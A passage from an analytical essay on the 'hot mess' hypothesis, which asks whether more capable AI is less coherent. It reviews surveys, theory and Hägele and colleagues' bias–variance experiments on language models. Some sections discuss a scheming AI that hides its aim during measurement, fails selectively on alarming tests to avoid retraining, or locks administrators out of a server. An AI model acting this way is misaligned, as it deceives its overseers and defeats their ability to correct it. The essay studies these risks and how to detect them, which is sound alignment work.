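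Ratings of organisations were also offset from those of individual people. A company's internal rules may direct many people towards a more coherent goal than any of them could pursue alone. The offset could also have arisen because raters didn't know how to compare a company with a person. At least one rater ranked every organisation as smarter than every individual human, reasoning that organisations are made of humans.

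The raters mostly agreed about intelligence, even when comparing entities from different categories, but their coherence rankings often differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the negative relationship between intelligence and coherence was larger than the statistical uncertainty in the averages. That makes it less likely that the pattern arose by chance, but it doesn't show that the raters were all judging the same property when they ranked coherence. If they weren't, their average ranking could be precise without measuring any one property.

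### What the raters may have been judging

The three versions of the question use different senses of coherence. The first means having a single fixed goal, the second is closer to having consistent preferences, and the third means having parts that work together. A charitable foundation that funds malaria nets, an opera house and a football club, and manages all three projects superbly, would be largely incoherent in the first sense but coherent in the third. The opposite would be true of a man who cares only about losing weight but starts a new diet every Monday and abandons it by Wednesday.

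A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar point. They expect the first two versions to make people picture something that wants a specific, well-defined thing, which is largely why a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. On that reading, the survey shows only that more intelligent agents can pursue goals that are more complicated and less related to one another. This would still count against the idea that intelligence brings a single goal, but it wouldn't show that smarter agents undermine their own goals more often, which is what "hot mess" suggests.

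Another difficulty is that raters judging intelligence had to ignore how well an entity uses its abilities, whereas developers and their customers care about the work a system gets done. If two software firms had equally talented staff, but one finished its products while the other lost half its effort to internal quarrels, raters should rank them equally for intelligence, but customers would call the first more capable. A survey that ranked entities by what they accomplish might therefore have found a weaker relationship, or even a positive one.

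The way people choose examples could also create a negative relationship between intelligence and coherence where none exists. Suppose half of all organisations are clever and half are dull, and half of each kind are well coordinated. Organisations that are clever or well coordinated become well known, and those that are neither stay obscure. Every well-known dull organisation is then well coordinated, but only half of the well-known clever ones are, so cleverness seems to go with disorder. Something like this could affect a list of institutions drawn from one person's memory. It is a less convincing explanation for the organisms, since cleverness and coordination aren't why people know about oak trees.

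Raters may also find cleverer creatures harder to understand, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges, and mistake this for incoherence.

Even if the raters were right about every entry, animals and companies would be a poor guide to future AI. An animal's intelligence developed along with hunger, fear and an interest in mates, which often conflict. A company grows by hiring people who have their own careers to think about. Developers can train a model repeatedly on the same kind of task, discard the versions that do badly and copy the best one exactly. This might make AI more coherent than a company of similar ability, or it might introduce conflicts that no company has. The survey included machine learning models, but only ones that existed by early 2023, before developers began training language models to reason at length and work for hours as agents.

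*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* therefore has good reason to call it "unserious" that Hägele and colleagues present the survey as a separate line of evidence alongside experiments on AI models. The survey is more useful as evidence of how people use the word "coherent". The commenter who distinguished relative from absolute coherence thinks the raters were judging something real, and probably agrees with most of their judgements. In that commenter's terms, the raters were ranking relative coherence.

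Sohl-Dickstein wanted better measurements. For animals and organisations, he proposed estimating how much of a scarce resource, such as food, time or money, they use for things unrelated to an animal's survival and reproduction or an organisation's mission. This would be more objective than a ranking, but researchers would still have to judge whether a young animal's play counts as preparation for survival, and whether a charity's fundraising counts as part of its mission. For machine learning models, he proposed checking whether performance stays the same when researchers slightly change the task or the random seed. This is close to the error measurements he and his co-authors published in 2026.

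He also allows that the relationship could reverse. A sufficiently intelligent AI might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as Omohundro expects. Perhaps humans already do something similar when they set up organisations with a mission. If intelligence and coherence began to rise together in AI systems, he would treat it as a warning sign, which is sensible. But because the relationship could reverse, even a perfect survey of existing entities couldn't tell us how coherent a superintelligence would be.

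### Optimisers as a set of measure zero

In 2026, Hägele and colleagues gave a more mathematical reason to expect incoherence. They start from the premise that language models are dynamical systems. We can think of a model's state as the text it has written so far, which changes whenever the model adds a word. Some dynamical systems are also optimisers, meaning that their changes keep reducing a fixed quantity called a loss. A ball rolling to rest in a bowl is one example, with its energy as the loss. They argue that a generic dynamical system is often very hard to turn into an optimiser, because the systems that optimise a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems.

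Measure is a general term that covers length, area, volume and probability. An infinitely thin line across a sheet of paper has length but no area, so it has measure zero on the sheet. A dart landing at random on the paper has zero probability of hitting the line, even though the line contains infinitely many points. But things with measure zero can still be common in everyday life. Fractions have measure zero among the numbers between 0 and 1, yet every price or exam mark written as a decimal is a fraction.

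A small invented system shows where the zero comes from. Suppose two numbers, $x$ and $y$, describe the system's state, and they change at the rates

$$\dot{x} = ax + by, \qquad \dot{y} = cx + dy.$$

The system follows the steepest route down some fixed landscape only if $b = c$. Otherwise its motion includes a rotation that no such landscape could produce. If we choose $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ at random from a continuous range, the probability that $b$ equals $c$ is zero. A system with ten variables would have to satisfy 45 such equalities, and one with 1,000 variables would have to satisfy 499,500.

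This result depends partly on requiring perfect optimisation. As Grace observed, real goal-directed systems only approximate ideal maximisers, and an approximate optimiser could be just as dangerous. Suppose we choose $b$ and $c$ at random between −1 and 1, and accept any pair that differs by no more than 0.1. Just under 10 percent of systems then pass, so the passing set no longer has measure zero. With ten variables, however, all 45 pairs must pass, and the probability falls below one in $10^{45}$. Steepest descent is also a strict standard, since a system can make steady progress downhill without taking the steepest route.

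The effect of adding variables is therefore a more serious consideration than the exact zero. Hägele and colleagues argue that a model's range of possible states and actions expands as it gains abilities, which makes the model harder to constrain. In their accompanying blog post, they add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They conclude that we shouldn't expect AI to act as a coherent optimiser without considerable effort.

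### Training as a directed search

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* lets Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, reply. Claude answers that almost every interesting property has measure zero among dynamical systems, including writing grammatical English and doing arithmetic. If that were a reason not to expect a property, we shouldn't expect language models to write sentences. They do, because training repeatedly adjusts systems towards the behaviour developers want rather than choosing them at random.

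This reply is correct, and it defeats the argument from measure zero. Someone who draws twenty words at random from a dictionary will almost never get a sentence, but we can't infer from that what a novelist will write. To predict what a trained system will be like, we have to know what its training favours and how effectively, not how many other systems are mathematically possible.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are already putting in the considerable effort that Hägele and colleagues consider necessary. This is true of the effort to make AI good at long, difficult tasks. But nearly every sentence in a model's training data pushes it towards grammatical English, whereas ordinary training doesn't directly reward pursuing the same goal in every task. The comparison with grammar is therefore much better evidence that AI will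 become competent than that it will become single-minded.

Hägele and colleagues also claim that we shouldn't expect it to be easier to train a model to be an optimiser than to give it other properties, such as wanting what its developers want. The post replies that there are reasons to think it is easier, but doesn't explain them. One possible reason is that developers can more easily check whether a model has succeeded at a task than whether it has good intentions.

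Hägele and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't involve choosing systems at random. Small variations in what an agent does tend to accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Similarly, a ship that drifts about a metre to the left or right at random each minute will typically be about 100 metres off course after 10,000 minutes. If the crew removes half of the accumulated error every minute, the ship will typically stay little more than a metre off course, however long the voyage lasts.

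This is a good reason to expect long tasks to produce more varied results, but it doesn't imply that smarter agents will vary more. A more capable agent may take on longer tasks, but it may also be better at correcting its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues point out that some mistakes can't be corrected, because actions in the real world are often irreversible. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't recover it by noticing the mistake. When a mistake can be corrected, the agent needs a target to correct towards, but a user's request can be that target until the job is finished.

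## Why a capable agent can look incoherent to observers

To judge whether an animal or an AI is acting coherently, we need to know its goal, but we often have to infer that goal from the same behaviour we want to judge. If we infer the wrong one, sensible actions will look like mistakes. A crow that leaves a nut on a busy road seems to be abandoning its food, until a car cracks the shell and the crow comes back to eat.

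As a caveat to his survey, Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but we understand less of what crows do because they are smarter.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

We usually work out what people want by watching what they do and assuming they are reasonably good at getting it. Inverse reinforcement learning uses programs to do the same. These programs tend to model people as acting optimally apart from random slips, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. Given data on a man who sets his alarm for six every night and sleeps through it every morning, such a program might infer that he enjoys the noise. To do better, it would have to infer how he plans as well as what he wants.

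Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't settle both questions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The behaviour is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if

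$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose a diner orders soup whenever the menu offers soup or salad. At least three explanations fit:

| Diner | Reward for soup | Reward for salad | How the diner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Orders soup whatever the rewards are |

Someone who regularly orders soup could be a rational diner who likes it, an anti-rational diner who dislikes it and always makes the worst choice available, or an indifferent diner who orders it out of habit. The same lunches could therefore reflect perfect success, perfect self-sabotage or the absence of any goal.

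An observer can always explain a person's behaviour as anti-rational. If a planner $p$ turns the reward $R$ into the policy $\pi$, and $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. In fact, any reward function fits any policy if the planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even though they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

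When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A planner and a reward function together determine the policy, so a program that outputs the pair needs only a little more code to output the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into a bad explanation, such as "do this whatever the reward" or, as in Shah's construction, "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does". These bad explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite either.

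The result depends on using a programming language that can express these steps briefly. One could design a language that expressed the right explanation in a single character, but only by knowing that explanation beforehand.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the bad ones, because it would have to specify every bias, including how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect seems weaker for wine. They may be right. But if the brain computes behaviour from desires, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might do so too, and the sensible explanation would then be about as short as the others. Even then, it would be only one of several equally simple explanations.

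"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that observers need "normative assumptions" to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. These are beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational. Humans must share many of them, since they often agree about one another's motives. For example, we assume that someone who wins every game of chess is trying to win, rather than trying to lose and failing every time. We have much less experience to draw on when choosing assumptions that suit an AI.

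### Order that looks like disorder

An agent often knows something that its observers don't. A driver who leaves an empty motorway for a winding back road may have heard on the radio that a bridge ahead is closed. An agent's actions will puzzle us more often if it notices more of what we miss.

A capable agent may look incoherent because its goal has many parts or depends on circumstances. For example, a doctor may give a drug to one patient but refuse it to another with the same symptoms because the second patient is pregnant. If an agent's values change as it learns, its actions over several years may not serve one fixed goal, even if each made sense at the time. In that case, an observer who says that the agent lacks a single goal is correct.

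Observers may also expect more of a more capable agent. Few people would call a robot lawnmower self-defeating for running over the tulips, but a gardener who did the same would look careless because he could have steered round them. He might seem less coherent than the robot even if he destroyed fewer flowers.

An agent that is exploring can look indecisive. Someone who moves to a new town and eats at twenty restaurants in twenty days seems to have no favourite. But if they then go to the best one every week for five years, the twenty days served a consistent goal of eating well. A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that an AI may have good reasons to do different things on different attempts, and that a perfectly uniform language model would be largely useless to them for creative writing.

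### Choosing at random on purpose

That commenter also objects that the best players of some games choose their moves at random. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose the winner takes one point from the loser and a draw pays nothing. If Ann plays each move a third of the time, any opponent can expect to win, lose and draw equally often. If she favours rock, her opponent can profit by playing paper. The table gives the opponent's average gain per game against two of Ann's possible strategies:

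| Opponent always plays | Ann plays each move a third of the time | Ann plays 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 0 | −0.1 |

To be safe, Ann has to play rock, paper and scissors equally often and make each move unpredictable, even to someone who knows her strategy. If she always played them in that order, an opponent who noticed would win every game. When she plays safely, a list of her moves looks just like noise, although no opponent can exploit her.

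The commenter therefore objects that such a player would count as heavily incoherent under error-incoherence, the measure Hägele and colleagues use. The objection is fair for games and other contests, where variation isn't necessarily a fault. It is weaker when a question has only one right answer, because an agent that knows the answer gains nothing by sometimes giving a different one.

Someone who doesn't understand rock-paper-scissors and chooses by rolling a die will produce the same kind of record as Ann. We can tell them apart by changing the stakes. Suppose a win with rock now takes two points from the loser, while other wins still take one. The unexploitable strategy is then to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Rock becomes rarer even though it wins more points, because players need paper more often to defend against it. Ann would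 switch to this strategy, but the person with the die would still play each move a third of the time, so an opponent who always played rock would gain a third of a point per game on average.

### Hiding an aim

An agent may also hide what it wants. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* warns, in an author comment, that a deceptive AI could look incoherent but friendly while researchers are measuring it. This bears on Sohl-Dickstein's reassuring claim that a single-minded AI with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on us, whereas an incoherent AI would be obviously incoherent at every stage of development. Developers probably would notice the incoherence, but that wouldn't rule out a hidden goal.

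Another commenter replied that there are reasons to expect a scheming AI's behaviour to vary little. This seems right for most of its work. An AI that wants to avoid retraining should do its assigned jobs reliably, because random failures give developers a reason to retrain it. It would do better to fail selectively, for instance on tests of a skill that would alarm its developers. Such failures would follow a pattern that researchers could look for.

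### Yudkowsky's opposite prediction

Yudkowsky expects highly capable agents to look coherent to us, for reasons he gives in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* on Arbital, which was a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment. As in the argument that Shah reported, a more capable agent can find any mistake simple enough for humans to predict. Yudkowsky adds that a mistake large enough to be worth our attention does enough damage for the agent to want to remove it. Similarly, a chess champion may well blunder, but a beginner can't predict where, because the champion would avoid any blunder that a beginner could foresee.

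Perfect coherence would require too much computation, so Yudkowsky doesn't predict it. Suppose B is a preliminary result that makes a theorem, A, much easier to prove. Someone asks an agent how likely A is to be true, and then how likely it is that A and B are both true. The second question draws the agent's attention to B, so it may give a higher probability the second time, even though A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. A human could notice this error afterwards, but Yudkowsky claims that humans won't be able to predict a specific large error of this kind before it happens.

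He also allows for exceptions. An agent may keep an inconsistency that does no harm. Developers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers, and prevent it from improving itself. The argument may not apply to some kinds of mind. He therefore advises against any safety plan that depends on advanced AI becoming coherent.

The last step of his argument is the weakest. He suggests that if we can't predict an agent's particular failures of coherence, we should reason about it as if it were coherent, and he knows of no relevant case where this would go wrong. But we can often predict how many failures there will be without knowing where. A publisher can't say which pages of a new novel contain misprints, but may know from experience that there will be about ten. Similarly, if an AI abandons its task and starts deleting files in one run out of a hundred, its owner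 should keep backups even though nobody can predict which run will fail.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Sohl-Dickstein's point about crows and Yudkowsky's prediction can both be correct. A smarter agent may do more things that we don't understand, while making fewer mistakes that we could have pointed out beforehand. We may also be able to predict the results of its actions without predicting the actions themselves.

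Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same ones. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves when they built a program that played better than they did. But they still knew it would try to win, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

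Yudkowsky uses Kasparov as an example in *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak player predicting Kasparov's next move can only guess at the best move, and would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore helps the weak player predict who will win, but not which moves Kasparov will make.

Even the results may be predictable only on average. Ann can lose any particular game of rock-paper-scissors, but over thousands of games nobody should beat her much more often than she beats them.

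The two views make different predictions about how well smarter agents do. If smarter agents undermine themselves more, as Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis implies, this should show in their results as well as in actions that puzzle us. We would see talented players lose games from winning positions, or companies spend heavily on projects and then cancel them for no reason anyone inside could give.

In chess, we know before the game begins what counts as winning. With an unfamiliar AI, we would have to infer its goal from the results that keep recurring, and some results recur without any goal. A pinball takes a different route every time but always ends up at the bottom of the machine, and if we block its path, it stays where it is. When an opponent blocks an attack by the chess program Deep Blue, the program searches for another way to win, which is much better evidence of a goal.

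### Trying to measure goal-directedness

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It mainly criticises a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which an agent is more goal-directed the better we can predict its decisions by assuming it optimises a particular utility function. For example, a mouse in a maze with cheese scores lowest if it turns at random and highest if it always takes the best route to the cheese.

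If the maze contains no cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse that searches desperately and a mouse that doesn't care both score zero. Zero is the highest score possible in that maze, so it doesn't show that neither mouse wants cheese. Something similar happens if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity rather than a lack of interest. Rajcic and Søgaard consider such problems fairly easy to fix. They mention work by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what an agent can do and then how fully it uses that ability on a task.

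They think it is harder to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, relief from hunger, or to stop another mouse from eating. Any of these goals could produce the same path through the maze. New experiments can rule some of them out, but we can always describe the goal in more detail. How much this matters depends on what we need to predict. If an AI is trying to lock administrators out of a server, the administrators can respond without knowing whether it cares about that server or about servers in general. But they would need to know this to predict what it would do on another machine.

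An agent's behaviour is even harder to interpret when other agents are present. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can both smell the cheese and see each other's decisions. If one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing, or it may just be bad at following a scent. To tell which, the second mouse has to consider what the first expects it to do. This calculation quickly becomes impractical because its size grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

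Researchers have also looked for goals inside AI systems. Xu and Rivera train a probe, a small program meant to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems may implement the same goal in very different ways. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case its brain need not represent cheese.

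Rajcic and Søgaard tested their scepticism by training up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained probes to read a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and identify which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence about AI agents. Sorting points into two groups is hardly the kind of goal that worries people, and these probes read raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's read a model's activity while it runs.

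Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting AI agents into realistic simulations with other agents and observing how their behaviour develops. Researchers could see whether an agent persists when it meets an obstacle, or whether it responds to social norms, without deciding beforehand what it wants. They compare this to training pilots in flight simulators. They also cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, which suggests to them that animals can behave purposefully without representing a particular goal.

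Simulations would show behaviour that a maze can't, but someone would still have to interpret it. A program that sends the same failed command a thousand times is persistent, but that kind of persistence is hardly evidence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that simulations may also become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on the goal and the model of the agent that researchers choose, but some choices are better than others. If a hungry mouse repeatedly walks past cheese it can easily reach, "this mouse wants cheese" is a bad explanation, however we define the details. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

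### Telling hidden order from real disorder

Observers can often get closer to telling whether behaviour is ordered or just noise by changing something that should affect it only if the suspected order exists.

| Suspected explanation | What to change | Result if it is right | Result if the behaviour is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows more than we do | Tell the observers what it knows | They predict its next choices better | Its choices remain as surprising |
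| Its goal depends on circumstances | Change one detail of a case, many times | The same detail has the same effect | The effect differs each time |
| It is exploring | Let it use what it learns | It settles on what works | It keeps varying as much as before |
| It randomises on purpose | Change the payoffs | It adjusts how often it makes each choice | The frequencies don't follow the payoffs |
| It is hiding an aim | Vary whether failure would help that aim | It fails more often when failing helps | It fails equally often either way |

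None of these tests is conclusive. An agent may sensibly keep exploring if its surroundings keep changing. A language model that starts each attempt with no memory of the others can't settle on what works, but training might still have taught it to vary its attempts so that a person can pick the best. An agent that recognises a test for hidden aims may behave differently during it.

The tests also require someone to say what the hidden order is before seeing the results. Otherwise, no result could count against the claim that an agent only looks incoherent. If the agent ruins a project it was supposed to want, a defender can say it wanted something subtler, and can revise the goal again after the next failure. Shah's construction guarantees that some utility function will fit the agent's behaviour.

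Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions at each step. An observer who thinks it has a secret plan, but has no idea which action the plan requires, gives each action a probability of 10 percent. An observer who thinks it acts at random does the same, so nothing the agent does can favour one view over the other. But if the first observer gives one action a 90 percent chance and spreads the remaining 10 percent evenly over the others, each correct prediction multiplies the odds that the agent has a plan by nine, and each wrong prediction divides them by nine. Five correct predictions in a row multiply the odds by $9^5$, or 59,049.

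People who see only noise also need to make claims that could be proved wrong. If they dismiss every action they can't explain as a random error, they will never discover a plan they failed to understand. Yudkowsky's prediction could become untestable too. If an extremely capable AI makes a large, predictable mistake, a defender can always reply that it wasn't "sufficiently optimized", unless they said beforehand how much optimisation would be enough.

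## Splitting model errors into consistent and inconsistent parts

An AI that single-mindedly pursued the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time it attempts a task, while an AI with no stable goal should fail differently from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues used this idea to make the hot mess hypothesis measurable. They gave language models the same tasks many times and split the errors into bias, which repeats across runs, and variance, which doesn't. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

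Statisticians usually apply this split to a training method by training a model many times and seeing how much the results differ. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each trained model fixed and varied the random numbers used to generate its answers. On some tasks they also varied the examples given before the question.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has three options, A is correct, and a model answers it ten times. We can write each answer as three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so that A is (1, 0, 0). The error of an answer is its squared distance from the correct one, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. If $y$ is the correct answer, $f$ the answer in one run and $\bar f$ the average over all runs, then

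$$\underbrace{\text{average of } \|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\text{average of } \|\bar f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

A model that answers A six times, B three times and C once has the average answer (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Its squared bias is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$. Four wrong answers in ten give an error of 0.8, so the variance is 0.54 and the error-incoherence is 0.54 / 0.8, or 0.675. The table compares this model with three others:

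| Answers in ten runs | Bias squared | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 A, 3 B, 1 C | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 A, 9 B | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| 10 B | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The model that answers A nine times makes fewer mistakes than the first model and varies less, but it scores as more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have lower error and higher error-incoherence. They wanted to know what kind of errors a model makes, separately from how often it makes them.

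In this example, however, error-incoherence isn't separate from accuracy. If a model gives the right answer in a fraction $p$ of its runs and the same wrong answer in the rest, its error is $2(1-p)$ and its variance is $2p(1-p)$. Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of $p$, which is also the model's accuracy.

A high error-incoherence score can be hard to interpret. If an agent does its job properly in 99% of runs and steals the same password in the other 1%, its error-incoherence would be 0.99, even though its errors are all the same. The score depends on whether all the runs agree with one another, but to detect a hidden goal we would also want to know whether the errors do.

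### The version with probabilities

The main results for multiple-choice questions use a different measure of error. Hägele and colleagues asked the leading commercial models for the probability that each option was correct, which also let the models express doubt. The error in a run is $-\ln f(c)$, where $f(c)$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct option $c$. It is zero if the model is certain of the right answer and grows without limit as $f(c)$ approaches zero. The split is now

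$$\underbrace{\text{average of } -\ln f(c)}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{-\ln \bar f(c)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\text{average of } \mathrm{KL}(\bar f\,\|\,f)}_{\text{variance}},$$

where KL is the same measure of difference between probability distributions that Karwowski and Douglas used. Here $\bar f$ isn't an ordinary average. To find it, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities, converts the results back into probabilities and rescales them so that they add up to 1.

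Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the right one a probability of 80 percent in one run and 20 percent in the next. The two errors are 0.22 and 1.61, which average 0.92. The central answer $\bar f$ gives each option 50 percent, so the bias term is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The variance is the remaining 0.22, and the error-incoherence is 0.24.

Some models answered with a single letter, which amounts to giving one option a probability of 1 and the others 0. Hägele and colleagues replaced each zero with about one in a trillion, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. This small change turned out to matter a great deal.

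They also tried the squared-error version and one that counts only whether an answer is right. They report the same general patterns with all three, although the right-or-wrong version can't give a share for a whole set of questions.

### What the models had to do

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. All are reasoning models.

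The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The models answered each question at least 30 times, with ten sets of examples and three runs for each set. A check with o3-mini showed that the overall figures stabilise by around 30 runs, although those for a single question may not.

For programming, they used 500 tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent has to repair a fault in real software. Automatic tests then score the result, with 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure, and the error is the average squared difference between these scores and 1. Suppose a task has four tests. An agent that always fails the same one has an error of 0.25, all of it bias. An agent that fails one test chosen at random each time has the same error, but three-quarters of it is variance. The split therefore distinguishes consistent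 failures from changing ones here, as one would hope.

The last group of questions was about AI safety, for example whether a model wants to avoid being switched off or would accept changes to its objectives. In the multiple-choice version, the answer the test's designers considered safe was scored as correct. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every run, but Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable.

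They also asked the safety questions without answer options. This left no correct answer to measure bias against, so they used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how spread out the lists were.

### Errors vary more when models reason for longer

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much a model wrote, on average, before answering. Error-incoherence rose on the science and safety questions as the amount of reasoning increased, and on the programming tasks as the number of actions increased. Answers to the open-ended safety questions also became more varied, with a few exceptions. On GPQA, the large and small Qwen3 models had nearly the same error-incoherence at each reasoning length, even though the large ones got more answers right.

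The link between accuracy and error-incoherence in the worked example can't easily explain this result. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, and lower accuracy by itself should have reduced the share of their error that comes from variance.

Difficulty is a more obvious explanation. A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* called the result trivial, because everyone makes more slips on harder tasks and there is no reason to expect a consistent wrong aim to grow with difficulty too. Hägele and colleagues agree that the result is perhaps unsurprising. To separate length from difficulty, they compared runs on the same question, split at the median reasoning length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence. The same was true on SWE-bench when they split runs by number of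 actions.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that this comparison still doesn't settle the matter. For many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two options, while a long one can support several. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The critique accepts that length and error-incoherence are correlated, but concludes that we can't learn anything about the models from the experiment.

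That conclusion is a little too strong, because someone who uses an agent for long jobs needs to know that its failures will be hard to predict, whatever the reason. But the critique is right that the comparison doesn't show that longer thinking makes a model less consistent.

Long reasoning is probably more a sign that a model is struggling than the cause of its inconsistency. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, and accuracy on GPQA improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Similarly, the pupils who spend longest on an exam question are often unsure of the answer, but giving the whole class more time doesn't make the pupils less sure.

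Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger reasoning budgets help models go back and correct their mistakes. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA. On MMLU, the models that wrote "Wait" more often on a group of questions tended to be less consistent on those questions.

Averaging several attempts has a more predictable effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from the theory, variance was inversely proportional to group size, and the bias in the squared-error version didn't change. For the model that answers A six times in ten, averaging ten answers would reduce the variance from 0.54 to 0.054 and the error-incoherence from 0.675 to 0.17. An agent can't use this method if its first attempt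 has already sent an email or deleted a file.

### Three ways to lose track

A score for inconsistency doesn't explain what went wrong. One proposal made in response to the experiments distinguishes three kinds of failure:

| What went wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model had the information it needed but lost track of it during a long task | Repeat the information just before the decision |
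| The model never looked for the information | Offer it an explicit chance to ask or check |
| The model considered everything relevant and still chose badly | See which failures remain after the other two tests |

The proposal predicts that losing track of information causes most of the measured inconsistency and becomes more common as tasks get longer, while other failures stay about as common. It also predicts that the two remedies would prevent most failures. These predictions would be useful to test, but the proposal included no results.

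The three failures also aren't all variance. A model that never checks whether a file has a backup, or always makes the same bad trade-off between speed and safety, is making a consistent mistake, which Hägele and colleagues' method would count as bias. The prediction that most inconsistency comes from losing track is therefore partly true by definition. It also fits long programming jobs better than exam questions, where a model has little information to forget.

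### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They divided the MMLU questions into equal groups by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

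The paper's explanation is that the two kinds of error shrink at different rates. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4, while a model 100 times larger has a squared bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.13. Error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.68, although the larger model's answers vary much less.

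They repeated the test with two other families of downloadable models, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.

In a small artificial test, they also trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional function. The models were trained on 20,000 of the program's runs to write the next step as a string of digits. Each model was then run for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. The models always wrote the most likely digit, so the variation came from the different starting points rather than from repeated runs from the same point.

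Larger models followed the correct route for longer. As models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which Hägele and colleagues take to mean that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. The small models appeared consistent partly because they lost the route and got stuck, after which they stopped adding to the variance.

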